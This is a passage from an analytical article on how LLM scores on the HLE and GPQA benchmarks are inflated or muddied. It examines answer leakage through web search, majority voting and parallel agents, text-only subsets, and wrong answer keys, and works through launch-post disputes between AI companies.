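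Their main subject is Tongyi DeepResearch, the agent with 30 billion parameters, because its full search record is open to inspection. They ran it on five medical tests and on 149 biology and chemistry questions from HLE. On the HLE questions it scored 15.4% without search and 24.8% with it, or 23 and 37 correct answers. The 37 divide as follows, with the numbers of correct answers worked out from the paper's percentages:

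| What the agent retrieved | Questions | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suspicious link | 77 | 16 | 20.8% |
| Suspicious link only | 66 | 18 | 27.3% |
| Suspicious link and question context | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| Explicit answer | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| All questions | 149 | 37 | 24.8% |

The agent found explicit answers to three questions and got all three right. If it would otherwise have missed them all, the leaks added three correct answers out of 149, or 2.0 points. That leaves a net gain of 11 questions, or 7.4 points, for which the detector found no leaked answer.

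Yet Wang and colleagues write that contamination can inflate the score on these questions by up to 4%. They don't show the calculation, but the number matches the difference between the score on all questions (24.8%) and the score on the 77 questions with no suspicious link (20.8%). This subtraction attributes the agent's entire advantage on the other 72 questions to contamination, including the 66 where it saw only a suspicious link.

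There is little reason to think those links helped. The list of suspicious patterns includes all of GitHub and any address containing the word "question" or "test", so a page about a blood test could match. On two of the six benchmarks, accuracy was lower on questions with suspicious links than on the rest.

Wang and colleagues also estimated how each type of leak changes the agent's chance of reaching the right answer at any later step. On the HLE questions, a suspicious link multiplied that chance by 1.06, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. An explicit answer multiplied it by 8.9, but there were so few cases that the plausible range is wide, from 2.5 to 32.

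The 4-point figure is also unreliable. Accuracy was 8.4 points higher on questions with suspicious links than on those without, but the standard error of that difference is about 7 points for groups of this size, so chance could easily produce it. The 2 points from explicit answers are a better estimate for this run. They could be slightly too low if the detector missed a leak, or too high if the agent would have solved one of the three questions anyway.

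These results come from only 149 questions, all in biology or chemistry, whereas mathematics makes up 41% of HLE. Each answer is worth 0.7 points, and the 24.8% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. Three leaks in 149 are compatible with a true leak rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 6%, which includes Han and colleagues' 3.4%.

Wang and colleagues chose a version of these questions from which auditors had removed errors. It is probably the smaller, vetted set that the research organisation FutureHouse released after its own audit, as reported in The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Cleaner questions may leak more or less often than the rest. A stronger agent would also know more answers beforehand, so a leak would help it less often.

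Older tests suggest what could happen to HLE. MedMCQA, a 2022 collection of Indian medical entrance exam questions, circulates widely on exam-preparation sites. Tongyi DeepResearch found explicit answers to 24% of the questions, and search raised its score from 72.5% to 87.3%.

However, a high leak rate doesn't always mean a large gain. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a test based on American medical licensing exams. It scored 97% without search, which left little room for improvement, and 99% with it. Since the leak rate shows only how exposed a test is, measuring score inflation requires a second run in which the agent cannot reach the leaked pages.

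### What blocklists and transcript reviews can miss

Companies that report HLE scores with search describe three countermeasures in their launch documents. They use a blocklist to keep the agent away from sites known to carry the test, review the transcripts after the run for answers that seem to come from such a site, and regrade confirmed cases as wrong. However, OpenAI's post on deep research did not mention any such steps for HLE.

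A blocklist works only against addresses its author already knows. New copies appear under new names, and questions also spread through papers and forums. Wang and colleagues found that one research paper had reproduced questions from MedXpertQA, another of their medical tests. Blocking every site that might carry a question would also block much of the legitimate literature. The list also has to cover both the search tool and the page reader. If it covers only the page reader, the agent may still read the answer in the preview under a search result.

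Specialised search engines don't solve the problem either, because they can still leak answers when a test's questions come from the sources they search. Valyu Deep Research, which searches curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, had no leaks on 100 MedQA questions. But when Wang and colleagues tested it on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed abstracts, they found leaks for most questions. The rate is 78% in the main text of their paper but 65 out of 100 in the appendix.

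Transcript review can catch leaks from sites that nobody thought to block. Wang and colleagues automated this review with a detector for explicit answers and compared its results with human judgments on 160 questions from Medbullets, a medical test. The detector raised no false alarms and missed about one leak in six, though the miss rate is estimated from few cases. It is also designed to require a word-for-word match, so it ignores reworded questions. A looser rule would catch more of these but also flag honest research, such as an agent finding the original study behind a question.

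Suppose 3% of HLE's 2,500 questions leak to an agent, and the company's review misses one leak in six. About 12 or 13 leaked answers would stay in the score, adding at most half a point. Contamination would then be a minor problem for most comparisons, but outsiders can rarely check how good a review is. Wang and colleagues point out that commercial agents return a summary and a list of links instead of the full record of their searches.

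Regrading errs in the other direction, because it marks an answer wrong even if the agent would have found it without the leak. Regrading Wang and colleagues' three leaked questions lowers the score from 24.8% to 22.8%, while excluding them gives 23.3%. Rerunning the affected questions with the leaked pages blocked, as Han and colleagues did, is better but costs more.

GPQA and HLE both include a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that lets AI developers recognise the dataset and keep it out of training data. However, Han and colleagues found copies whose uploader had removed the string, and access restrictions on the official dataset don't apply to copies hosted elsewhere.

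Wang and colleagues would prefer to test all agents in a sandbox with the same fixed collection of documents. This would prevent most leaks and make the results repeatable, but the test would then measure search within a small collection, and users care about search on the real web.

### Do high scores with search refute the label?

The argument that they do can be set out in five steps:

1. Calling a question "Google-proof" means that access to a web search does not make it answerable.
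2. Models with web search now answer most of the questions on both tests.
3. They manage this because of what they find on the web.
4. What they find is ordinary source material, not the test itself.
5. Therefore web search does make the questions answerable, and the label is false.

Models with search now answer most of the questions. The best HLE score with tools among those compared earlier is 64.7%, and scores on GPQA Diamond are in the mid-90s. The useful pages also seem to be mostly ordinary ones rather than leaks. Both studies find leaks, but these account for around half a point in one and up to 2 points in the other, far less than the total gain from search.

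Web search contributes little to the scores, so that part of the argument is wrong. On GPQA, the Perplexity agents did about as well without search as with it. On HLE, search and code together account for only about an eighth of Claude Opus 5's score with tools, and the model, when given a browser, still got most of the questions wrong that it had missed closed-book.

For GPQA, at least, the argument also departs from the original claim, which was about skilled non-experts, not models with search. GPT-5 scored 85.7% on Diamond without tools, already above the experts' 81.3%. Giving such a model a browser is more like giving one to an expert than to a non-expert. A fairer test would take a model that scores close to chance without search and measure how much search improves its score.

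The nearest case in these studies is Tongyi DeepResearch, whose HLE score rose from 15.4% to 24.8%. Even counting leaked answers, it still got about three in four questions wrong. This result is only a rough substitute, because HLE is a different test and the agent knows far more than most people.

A non-expert who wants the answer to a GPQA question today can ask a chatbot and will usually get the right one, so the "Google-proof" label is useless as a guide to what a person with an ordinary internet connection can find out. But the person still can't tell whether the chatbot is right, which is the situation GPQA was built to study. If the chatbot is wrong on one question in twenty, half an hour of searching is unlikely to reveal which one.

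Another defence of the label is that finding and combining sources is itself a skill. On this view, an agent that reads twenty documents, rejects the misleading ones and pieces the answer together has done research, and its success doesn't show that the answer was easy to look up. HLE's rules support this view because they explicitly allowed questions that require non-trivial synthesis of published information, so an agent that solves such a question by synthesis is solving it as its author intended.

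This defence is plausible, but HLE is a poor test of the skill. Han and colleagues note that tests of this kind don't measure how well an agent searches, and they recommend tests built for that purpose. Even those can mislead. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tests whether search agents search or only verify what they already know. According to OpenTrain's summary, it has 335 questions about facts published within the previous 90 days, so that models can't know the answers from training. Every agent scored below 2% closed-book, and with search they scored 25 to 40 points lower than on the older BrowseComp.

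The drop may partly reflect other differences between the two tests' questions, but it does suggest that agents search much better when they already have a good idea of the answer. Some of the gain from search on HLE probably comes from checking half-remembered facts, which is much easier than finding unfamiliar ones. A higher HLE score with search could reflect either checking or finding.

Of the three claims, GPQA's holds up best. The model scores don't contradict the finding that skilled people with a browser and half an hour got 34%, although nobody seems to have repeated the trial with today's search engines. HLE's claim is true only if it means that a search can't answer the questions quickly. In early 2025 the organisers removed the questions that a simple search could answer, and better agents searching for longer have since found answers to a minority of the rest. The third claim,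 that the questions and answers are not online, is false for both public tests and can now be true only of questions that HLE's organisers have kept private.

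## Single answers, majority votes and parallel agents

A company can raise a model's score without letting it look anything up, by having it answer each question several times and combining the answers. In launches from 2024 and 2025, this added 1 to 7 points on GPQA Diamond. On a mathematics test, combining answers put a model from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, ahead of an OpenAI model that scored higher when each model answered only once.

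### Five ways to score one question

Suppose a closed-book model answers the invented question about coronene five times. The correct count is 20, but the model answers 18, 20, 18, 20 and 18, making the same mistake three times.

Its pass@1 on this question is 0.4. A majority vote submits 18 and scores nothing, while pass@5 counts the question as solved.

Another method uses a scoring model, a separate model trained to rate solutions. The system submits the highest-rated solution. If that is one of the two solutions that reach 20, the question earns a full mark, although a majority vote would have chosen a wrong answer.

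With parallel agents, several copies of the model work on the question at the same time, and a final step combines their work into one answer. That step can use the reasoning as well as the results, so it might recheck the work where the copies disagree, but it might also just take a vote. Companies seldom describe the step in enough detail for outsiders to tell which it does.

Pass@5 is the only one of these methods that a customer can't use, because someone with five answers and no answer key doesn't know which one is right. Parallel agents deliver a single answer, so a launch post can fairly label their score "pass@1", even though several copies of the model worked on the question.

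Evaluators usually estimate pass@k from a larger pool of answers. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026), a study of small models on a different task, defines it as the probability that at least one of *k* answers, drawn at random from *n*, is correct. If *c* of the *n* answers are correct, then

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. For the coronene question, pass@2 is 1 − 3/10, or 0.7. The study also subtracts the accuracy of a majority vote from pass@k. The difference is the share of questions on which the model found the right answer at least once but the vote threw it away.

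On multiple-choice tests, pass@k quickly loses its meaning as k grows. Blind guessing among four options has a pass@10 of 94%, so a high pass@10 on GPQA would be almost no evidence of a model's ability. Repeated guessing helps very little on HLE's exact-match questions.

### When a vote helps

A majority vote helps only on questions where the model's most frequent answer is right. The right answer doesn't need more than half the votes. If a model gives it 40% of the time and splits the rest evenly between two wrong answers, a vote over enough samples will select it.

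*Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves this for independent answers. As the number of votes grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability. The chance that the correct answer beats a given wrong one therefore approaches 1 if the correct answer is more probable, and 0 if it is less probable.

In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, a model has a 95% chance of answering each of 60 questions correctly, a 60% chance on each of another 20, and a 30% chance on each of the last 20. On each of those last 20, it chooses one particular wrong option half the time.

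| Questions | Chance that one answer is right | Expected marks, pass@1 | Marks from a large vote | Expected marks, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 95% | 57 | 60 | 60.0 |
| 20 | 60% | 12 | 20 | 19.8 |
| 20 | 30% (one wrong option: 50%) | 6 | 0 | 16.6 |
| **100** | | **75** | **80** | **96.4** |

The vote gains 11 marks on the first 80 questions and loses 6 on the last 20, so the score rises from 75% to 80%. Pass@10 would be 99.4%, and pass@k approaches 100% with more attempts, because the model has some chance of answering each question correctly. A good scoring model could achieve a result between the two, such as 90% if it kept the 80 marks and also picked the right answer on half of the last 20 questions.

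The same vote can also lower a score. If 20 questions had the 95% chance and 60 had the 30% chance, pass@1 would be 49% and a large vote would give only 40%. Voting is therefore riskier when the model is weak on the test.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports a similar result for majority voting, which researchers call self-consistency, on the 198 Diamond questions. The study used two small models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family. Voting backfired on 56.6% of the questions (about 112) for one model and 65.7% (about 130) for the other. The Llama result is weaker evidence because that model started close to chance.

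These percentages are shares of questions, not changes in the score. In the example with 75% and 80%, voting makes a correct answer less likely on a fifth of the questions but still raises the overall score.

Choosing the best number of votes for each question, from 1 to 64, would raise the models' scores by 14 to 17 points over single answers. That ceiling is somewhat too high, because the number is chosen using the same results it is judged on. The study also tested whether the choice could be made without the answer key, based on how much the answers agreed, how uncertain the model was while writing, or how strongly it preferred its chosen option over the others. None of these signals worked, and for these models, agreement among the answers was a poor sign that they were right.

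A scoring model can overrule a correct majority, so *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) counts the correct answers lost as well as the errors fixed. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves that using the ratings only to weight the votes can also keep failing, no matter how many answers are collected, even if the ratings are accurate.

### A 64-sample vote for o1

OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. The charts in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) showed pass@1 as a solid bar, with a shaded extension for the score from a majority vote over 64 answers, often written cons@64. They showed both scores for o1 and for the older GPT-4o.

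On GPQA Diamond, majority voting raised GPT-4o's score from 50.6% to 56.1%, but o1's only from 77.3% to 78.0%. Either o1 gave much the same answer every time, or it gained only slightly more questions than it lost. Its biology score fell from 69.2% to 68.4%, but Diamond has only 19 biology questions, so the drop amounts to a fraction of one question.

The table's voting score for o1-preview, the early version that OpenAI released that day, is probably a mistake. The table lists o1-preview at 73.3% for single answers and 78.3% with the vote, which would put it ahead of the full o1. But its voting scores by subject in the same table are 73.7% in biology, 60.2% in chemistry and 89.5% in physics. Diamond has 19, 93 and 86 questions in these subjects, so the scores correspond to 14, 56 and 77 correct answers, or 147 out of 198, which is 74.2%. The same calculation gives GPT-4o's overall voting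 score exactly and o1's to within 0.3 points. The vote therefore probably added about 1 point for o1-preview instead of 5.

Voting raised o1's score much more on the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition. Its average was 74% with single answers, 83% with a 64-answer vote and 93% when a learned scoring function picked from 1,000 answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so wrong answers tend to scatter, and the right one can win with a modest share of the votes. On GPQA, wrong answers are spread over only three options. The rise from 83% to 93% suggests that o1 often found correct answers that lost the vote, although the larger number of attempts may also have helped.

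### The Grok 3 charts

xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) gives the model 93.3% on the 2025 AIME and attributes this to its "highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)". The dispute that followed was about the comparison with OpenAI's o3-mini (high), which scored 86.6%.

OpenAI's 86.6% came from single answers. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* lists xAI's single-answer scores as 77.3% for Grok 3 and 82% for the smaller Grok 3 mini, both below OpenAI's figure. With majority voting, Grok 3 scored 93.3% and Grok 3 mini scored 90.8%, both above it.

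Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that the company had copied OpenAI's practice. Data Phoenix disagreed. OpenAI had shown a voting score for its older model o1 to show that o3-mini (high) could beat it with a single answer, so the losing model was the one given extra attempts. Babuschkin's defence has some merit, since OpenAI did publish voting scores and xAI did publish its single-answer ones, but readers who compared only the tallest bars got the models in the wrong order.

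The launch post is less clear about GPQA. It reports Grok 3's score of 84.6% right after the sentence about cons@64, but does not specify whether that score also comes from a majority vote.

### 256 samples for Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Five days after the Grok 3 post, Anthropic reported 84.8% on GPQA for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), the run used as much computation as 256 independent answers, with up to 64,000 tokens of thinking for each, and a learned scoring model chose the final answer. Anthropic found that accuracy kept rising with this method after the gains from a majority vote had levelled off.

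The model scored 78.2% on Diamond with extended thinking but no parallel sampling, according to *Anthropic Releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet Unified Reasoning Model Before OpenAI*. If the score with parallel sampling is also for Diamond, the method added 6.6 points. Going from 1 answer to 256 takes eight doublings, so each doubling added less than a point on average.

Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) gives a price of $15 per million output tokens, including thinking. At that price, 256 answers to one question would cost at most $246, for about 16 million tokens, and a single answer would cost just under a dollar. These figures assume that every answer uses its whole token budget. The model generally stops sooner, so the real costs were lower, but the ratio between them would be similar.

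Anthropic acknowledged that customers couldn't use parallel sampling in the newly released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They could set the thinking budget, request 256 answers and take a vote themselves, but they didn't have the scoring model Anthropic used to reach 84.8%. The 78.2% score was therefore closer to what a customer would get.

### Grok 4, one step at a time

Grok 4, which xAI launched in July 2025, has HLE scores from several different settings. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'* reports 25.4% for the model on its own, 38.6% with tools, and 44.4% for Grok 4 Heavy, a version that uses multiple agents. xAI also published a higher figure for Heavy, 50.7%.

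| System | Tools | Questions | HLE score | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | None | Full set | 25.4% | |
| Grok 4 | Python and web search | Full set | 38.6% | +13.2, from tools |
| Grok 4 Heavy | Python and web search | Full set | 44.4% | +5.8, from parallel agents |
| Grok 4 Heavy | Python and web search | Text-only subset | 50.7% | +6.3, from leaving out image questions |

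xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) calls Heavy the first model to reach 50% on HLE, but this is true only of the text-only subset. R&D World quotes a more precise claim by xAI researcher Tony Wu: a score of over 50% on the text-based problems, using tools and multiple agents together.

Even the 5.8-point gain from Grok 4 to Heavy combines several changes. xAI describes Heavy as "parallel test-time compute" that lets the model consider several hypotheses at once. An illustration in the launch post shows three agents, but the text doesn't give the number used for the benchmark. Weights & Biases' *xAI launches Grok 4* adds that the system chooses the best answer through something like a group deliberation. The gain could come from that deliberation or from having more attempts. Part of it may also come from tools, since more agents can run more searches. Comparing Heavy with a majority vote over several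 ordinary Grok 4 runs, with tools and the same total computation, would have helped separate these effects.

The series also has no score for Heavy without tools. OpenAI's launch figures for GPT-5, a month later, fill in all four combinations:

| | No tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.8% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5 pro | 30.7% | 42.0% |
| Grok 4 | 25.4% | 38.6% |
| Grok 4 Heavy | — | 44.4% |

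The extra computation in GPT-5 pro added 5.9 points without tools and 6.8 with them, so using both extra computation and tools raised the score by slightly more than the sum of their separate gains. If Grok 4 behaved similarly, Grok 4 Heavy would have scored around 30% without tools.

xAI labels its chart of the full set "with Python and Internet tools", and Beebom's *Elon Musk's Grok 4 AI Models Set New Benchmark Records* also gives Heavy's 44.4% as a tool-assisted score. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* incorrectly reports it as "without tools". This error would make Heavy appear almost 14 points ahead of GPT-5 pro when neither model uses tools.

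Wang and colleagues make the opposite mistake by citing the rise from 25.4% to 44.4% as an example of the gain from web retrieval, although the last part of the rise also involves parallel agents. The confusion began with the launch livestream. The programmer Simon Willison wrote the next day that he couldn't tell whether xAI's results were for Grok 4 or Grok 4 Heavy (Willison, in *Grok 4*).

Unlike the lead in the Grok 3 chart, Grok 4's lead in this one didn't depend on extra attempts, although Heavy widened it. With tools, single-agent Grok 4 scored 38.6%, compared with 26.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 24.9% for o3 in the same figures.

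On GPQA, Beebom lists 87.5% for Grok 4 and 88.9% for Heavy. The gain of 1.4 points is about three questions out of 198. Relative to Grok 4's errors, the gain is similar to the one on HLE, as Heavy made about 11% fewer errors on GPQA and 9% fewer on HLE. As with tools, the gain in points seems smaller on GPQA mainly because there are fewer errors to fix.

### "Pro", "Deep Think" and "max"

In 2026 high-compute modes have names such as "Pro", "Deep Think" and "max", which give little indication of how the extra computation is used. Anthropic's 2025 post on extended thinking distinguishes serial computation, where one line of reasoning runs for longer, from parallel computation, where several run at once. Reasoning effort normally controls serial computation. ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, treats the number of samples as a separate setting and warns that outsiders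 can't be sure which systems use it.

OpenAI introduced GPT-5 pro as a model that uses parallel computation, and Google describes Deep Think as following several lines of thought at once. Neither description includes the number of attempts. Anthropic's "max" is the highest level of its reasoning-effort setting. A max score can therefore come from one long answer and a Pro score from several combined answers, but a launch table may label both pass@1.

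The undisclosed number of attempts matters less to someone choosing a product if the mode is sold as it was scored. A GPT-5 pro subscriber gets the combined answer without having to know that number. Buyers do need to know how much the improvement costs. The Decoder's *Musk unveils Grok 4 as xAI's new AI model* lists Grok 4 at $30 a month and the subscription that includes Heavy at $300. For ten times the price, subscribers got a score 5.8 points higher on HLE and 1.4 points higher on GPQA, along with whatever else the subscription offered.

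Repeated sampling typically costs a lot for small gains. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* looks at systems that raise their scores by brute force and finds that, between benchmark scores of about 20% and 80%, cost grows roughly exponentially with each further percentage point. One model may therefore cost several times as much as another that scores three points lower, and the cheaper model might catch up if given the same budget. A chart of accuracy against cost, like Anthropic's for Claude Opus 5, shows customers how much accuracy they would lose at a lower effort setting.

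A subscription is not enough to check a score, because researchers have to send hundreds or thousands of questions to the same configuration, normally through an API, the interface that lets programs use a model. Outsiders can also use this method to look for undisclosed voting, which Epoch AI mentions as a way to inflate GPQA scores. In its launch post, xAI offered API access to Grok 4 but mentioned Heavy only as part of the $300 subscription. The illustration of Heavy at work shows it thinking for ten minutes. At that pace, running all 2,500 HLE questions one after another would take more than 17 days.

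## Full sets, text-only subsets and revised versions

xAI published two HLE scores with tools for Grok 4 Heavy in the same launch: 44.4% with the image questions and 50.7% without them. The choice of questions is easy to overlook because the sets share a name. At least seven sets now go by "HLE" and three by "GPQA". They differ in size and difficulty, in how many questions need an image, and in how many have a wrong reference answer.

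### Ten sets, two names

| Set | Questions | Date | Maker and contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA extended | 546 | November 2023 | Rein and colleagues; the set before their quality filters |
| GPQA main | 448 | November 2023 | Rein and colleagues; the set usually meant by plain "GPQA" in research papers |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | November 2023 | Rein and colleagues; the set usually meant in launch posts |
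| HLE, first version | 3,000 | January 2025 | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI |
| HLE, final version | 2,500 | April 2025 | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI |
| HLE text-only | About 2,150 | April 2025 | The final version without its image questions |
| HLE Bio/Chem Gold | Probably 149 | July 2025 | FutureHouse; vetted biology and chemistry questions |
| HLE-Verified | 2,500 | February 2026 | Researchers at Alibaba; the final version with corrections |
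| HLE-Rolling | Changes over time | Latest version September 2026 | Center for AI Safety; corrected and partly replaced questions |
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | In use by late 2026 | 272 questions with images, 728 without |

The GPQA sets are nested, with Diamond inside main and main inside extended. For HLE, Phan and colleagues announced 3,000 questions, but Scale Labs count 2,700 public ones at the end of the human review, and neither source explains the difference. Until 21 March 2025, anyone could report a faulty question through the organisers' "bug bounty". The clean-up that produced the final 2,500 questions included removing the confirmed errors. The leaderboard lists results on the older set as "HLE-preview".

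OpenAI's February 2025 launch table for deep research allows a rough check of the organisers' claim that the clean-up hardly affected scores. In that table, o1 scored 9.1% and GPT-4o scored 3.3%, compared with 8.0% and 2.7% on the final set. The 1.1-point difference for o1 is about an eighth of its score, though it would hardly matter for a model that scores 50%.

HLE-Rolling scores are harder to convert. According to Scale Labs, the Center for AI Safety released the current version on 17 September 2026, after a year of corrections based on internal checks and outside feedback. The organisers also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from the private set. Corrected answers should raise a model's score and harder questions should lower it, so it isn't obvious whether the score will rise or fall overall. A score on HLE-Rolling also needs a date, because the questions will change again.

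The swap also has a drawback, because a question that moves from the private set to the public one can no longer help show whether a model has memorised the exam. The organisers do have other private questions, since Phan and colleagues reopened submissions after the launch and built a second private set from the new submissions.

### How much the image questions matter

If a model answers a share *t* of the text questions and a share *i* of the image questions correctly, its score on the full exam is

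full score = 0.86*t* + 0.14*i*.

A model that gets 50% of the text questions and 35% of the image questions scores 47.9% on the full set. Reporting only the text questions would raise its score by 2.1 points. On HLE-Diamond, where 27% of the questions have images, the same two accuracies would give 45.9%. Its actual Diamond score would also depend on how hard those 1,000 questions are. Artificial Analysis includes HLE-Diamond in its index, so that component gives image questions about twice the weight they have in the original exam.

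Some models have scores on both the full set and the text-only subset. The full-set scores below come from Phan and colleagues, except those for the two newest models, which come from *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. The last column gives the values implied by the formula.

| Model | Full set | Text-only | Implied score on image questions |
|---|---|---|---|
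| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 2.3% | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | 4.3% | 3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | 4.6% | 5% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 7.8% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 22.1% | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 26.3% | 19% |

The text-only scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 are inferred from a separate leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)*, by using calibration errors to match its rows to the full-set results. Even if the matches are correct, the implied image scores are rough because only about 350 questions have images.

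These six models' scores on the full set and the text-only subset differ by a point or less, and o1 and GPT-4o scored slightly higher on the full set. Grok 4 Heavy's 6.3-point gap is therefore odd. If its two runs differed only in the questions, it got 51% of the text questions right and about 6% of the image questions. Either Grok 4 was very poor at reading images, or the runs differed in some other way.

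### Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 with a score of 44.9% on HLE with tools. The model can't read images, so Moonshot used the text-only subset. The company listed GPT-5 at 41.7% for comparison.

OpenAI reported 35.2% for GPT-5 with tools on the full set. The 41.7% in Moonshot's table therefore probably comes from a separate run on the text-only questions, which would make the comparison much fairer. If Moonshot had used OpenAI's figure, Kimi K2 Thinking would have appeared 9.7 points ahead instead of 3.2.

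Leaving out the image questions can't explain the whole 6.5-point difference between the two GPT-5 scores. Even if GPT-5 had missed every image question, 41.7% on the text questions would give it 35.9% on the full exam, which is more than OpenAI reported. Without tools, leaving out the image questions raised GPT-5's score by about one point. Most of the difference probably comes from the setup of the two runs, such as the search tool or the number of steps allowed. If Moonshot did the second run itself, a competitor measured a higher score for GPT-5 than OpenAI did.

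Kimi K2 Thinking's lead also depends on leaving out the image questions. If it took the full exam and got none of them right, it would score 38.6%. GPT-5 would match that by answering about 20% of the image questions correctly, and its implied score on them without tools is 19%, so the two models would be roughly level on the full exam. The 3.2-point lead matters for text-only work, but it is no reason to prefer Kimi K2 Thinking for interpreting diagrams.

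### Why a hard exam collects wrong answers

HLE's model filter cannot distinguish a question with a wrong reference answer from a hard one, because the models fail to match the reference answer in both cases. Nearly all the faulty questions therefore pass the filter.

Suppose that 5% of submitted questions have a wrong reference answer, and that the models miss 15% of the sound questions but fail to match the reference answer on 95% of the faulty ones. Of 1,000 submissions, about 143 sound questions and 48 faulty ones would pass the filter, so a quarter of the surviving questions would be faulty. These rates are invented, but they produce an overall pass rate of 19%, close to HLE's actual rate of about 13,000 in 70,000. Human reviewers then had to find the faulty questions that passed.

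Wrong reference answers put a ceiling on the score. If a share *e* of the questions have a wrong key, and a model never reproduces the wrong answer, then

observed score = (1 − *e*) × accuracy on the sound questions.

The organisers estimate that experts disagree with the answer key 15.4% of the time. If *e* is 15.4%, a perfect model would score 84.6%, and Claude Opus 5's 64.7% with tools would correspond to 76% of the sound questions. Differences between models also shrink, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 8.5.

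A model can exceed this 84.6% ceiling only by giving some of the wrong answers in the answer key, either because it makes the same mistakes as the question writers or because it has seen the key. The ceiling isn't a hard limit, since disagreement isn't proof of error, but an HLE score in the 90s would be a reason to suspect memorisation.

### FutureHouse's audit and the organisers' reply

FutureHouse published the best-known audit in July 2025. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), the researchers checked 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions with Crow, an AI agent that searches scientific papers, and with independent experts. Peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted around 30% of the official answers and supported around 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder puts the share of wrong or misleading answers at about 29%.

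This is a high error rate for those subjects, but they are a small part of the exam. Thirty percent of 321 is about 96 questions, or just under 4% of all 2,500. FutureHouse's audit didn't test whether the rest of HLE is equally unreliable.

The organisers replied in a revised version of their paper. Phan and colleagues had several experts review a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, let the question writers defend their answers, and found disagreement on about 18% of the questions. The rate rose to 25% when they counted a question as disputed if a single reviewer objected, a rule they consider close to FutureHouse's method.

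Much of the dispute is about the counting rule. FutureHouse's figure has a margin of error of about 5 points either way, enough to cover the gap between 25% and 29%. The choice between 18% and 25% depends on how much one trusts the lone dissenter. The organisers have a good argument for discounting a dissenter, who may not know the old paper that settles the matter. But letting authors respond gives a say to people who had prizes and co-authorship at stake. The true rate for these subjects may well lie between 18% and 25%.

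Phan and colleagues also point out that some questions are based on contributors' own experiments. The answers to these might well lack support in the literature, but this defence is weaker when published papers contradict them. Their other defence is that some multiple-choice questions require the most plausible option, not a perfect answer. That is reasonable if the question makes it clear. If it doesn't, a model that correctly rejects every option is marked wrong.

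The organisers announced HLE-Rolling in the same reply. They left the original 2,500 questions unchanged, so old and new scores remain comparable, but the errors are still there.

### Repairing the whole exam

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 HLE questions. Outside experts first judged each question, its answer and the worked solution, while several AI models made eight attempts at the question. In-house experts then decided which questions could stay unchanged, and only 668 passed.

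For the rest, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections that would preserve what each question was meant to test, and in-house experts chose among or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remain in the release, labeled "uncertain".

One correction concerns speculative decoding, a method of speeding up a language model. A draft model proposes the next word, and a target model accepts it with probability min(1, *p*/*q*), where *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the target and draft models assign to the word. The question was what the acceptance rate is when the same model plays both roles. In that case *p* = *q*, so the rate is exactly 1. The original answer was "less than 1", on the grounds that graphics chips run the two roles through different routines and round differently.

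Zhai and colleagues treat this as a confusion of theory with engineering. But the question's writer may have meant to test that engineering detail, which someone who had run such a system would know. Other corrections are harder to dispute. One answer placed the cause of a complete palsy of the nerve that controls most eye movements in the reticular formation, but the nerve's nuclei are in the midbrain.

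The count of 1,143 changed questions makes HLE look worse than it is, because it includes questions where only the worked solution changed. Graders never look at the solution, so these changes can't affect a score. The results allow an estimate of how many of the changes could affect one. All the results are for text-only questions and are averaged over five answers to each. "Altered questions" are those where the question or the answer changed.

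| Model | HLE | HLE-Verified | Altered questions, old version | Altered questions, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
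| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

If the whole gain comes from the altered questions, their share of the full text set equals a model's gain on that set divided by its gain on the altered questions. For five of the seven models, this gives 26%, or roughly 560 questions. That is still well above the organisers' 15.4%, although some alterations only fixed notation and may not have changed the right answer.

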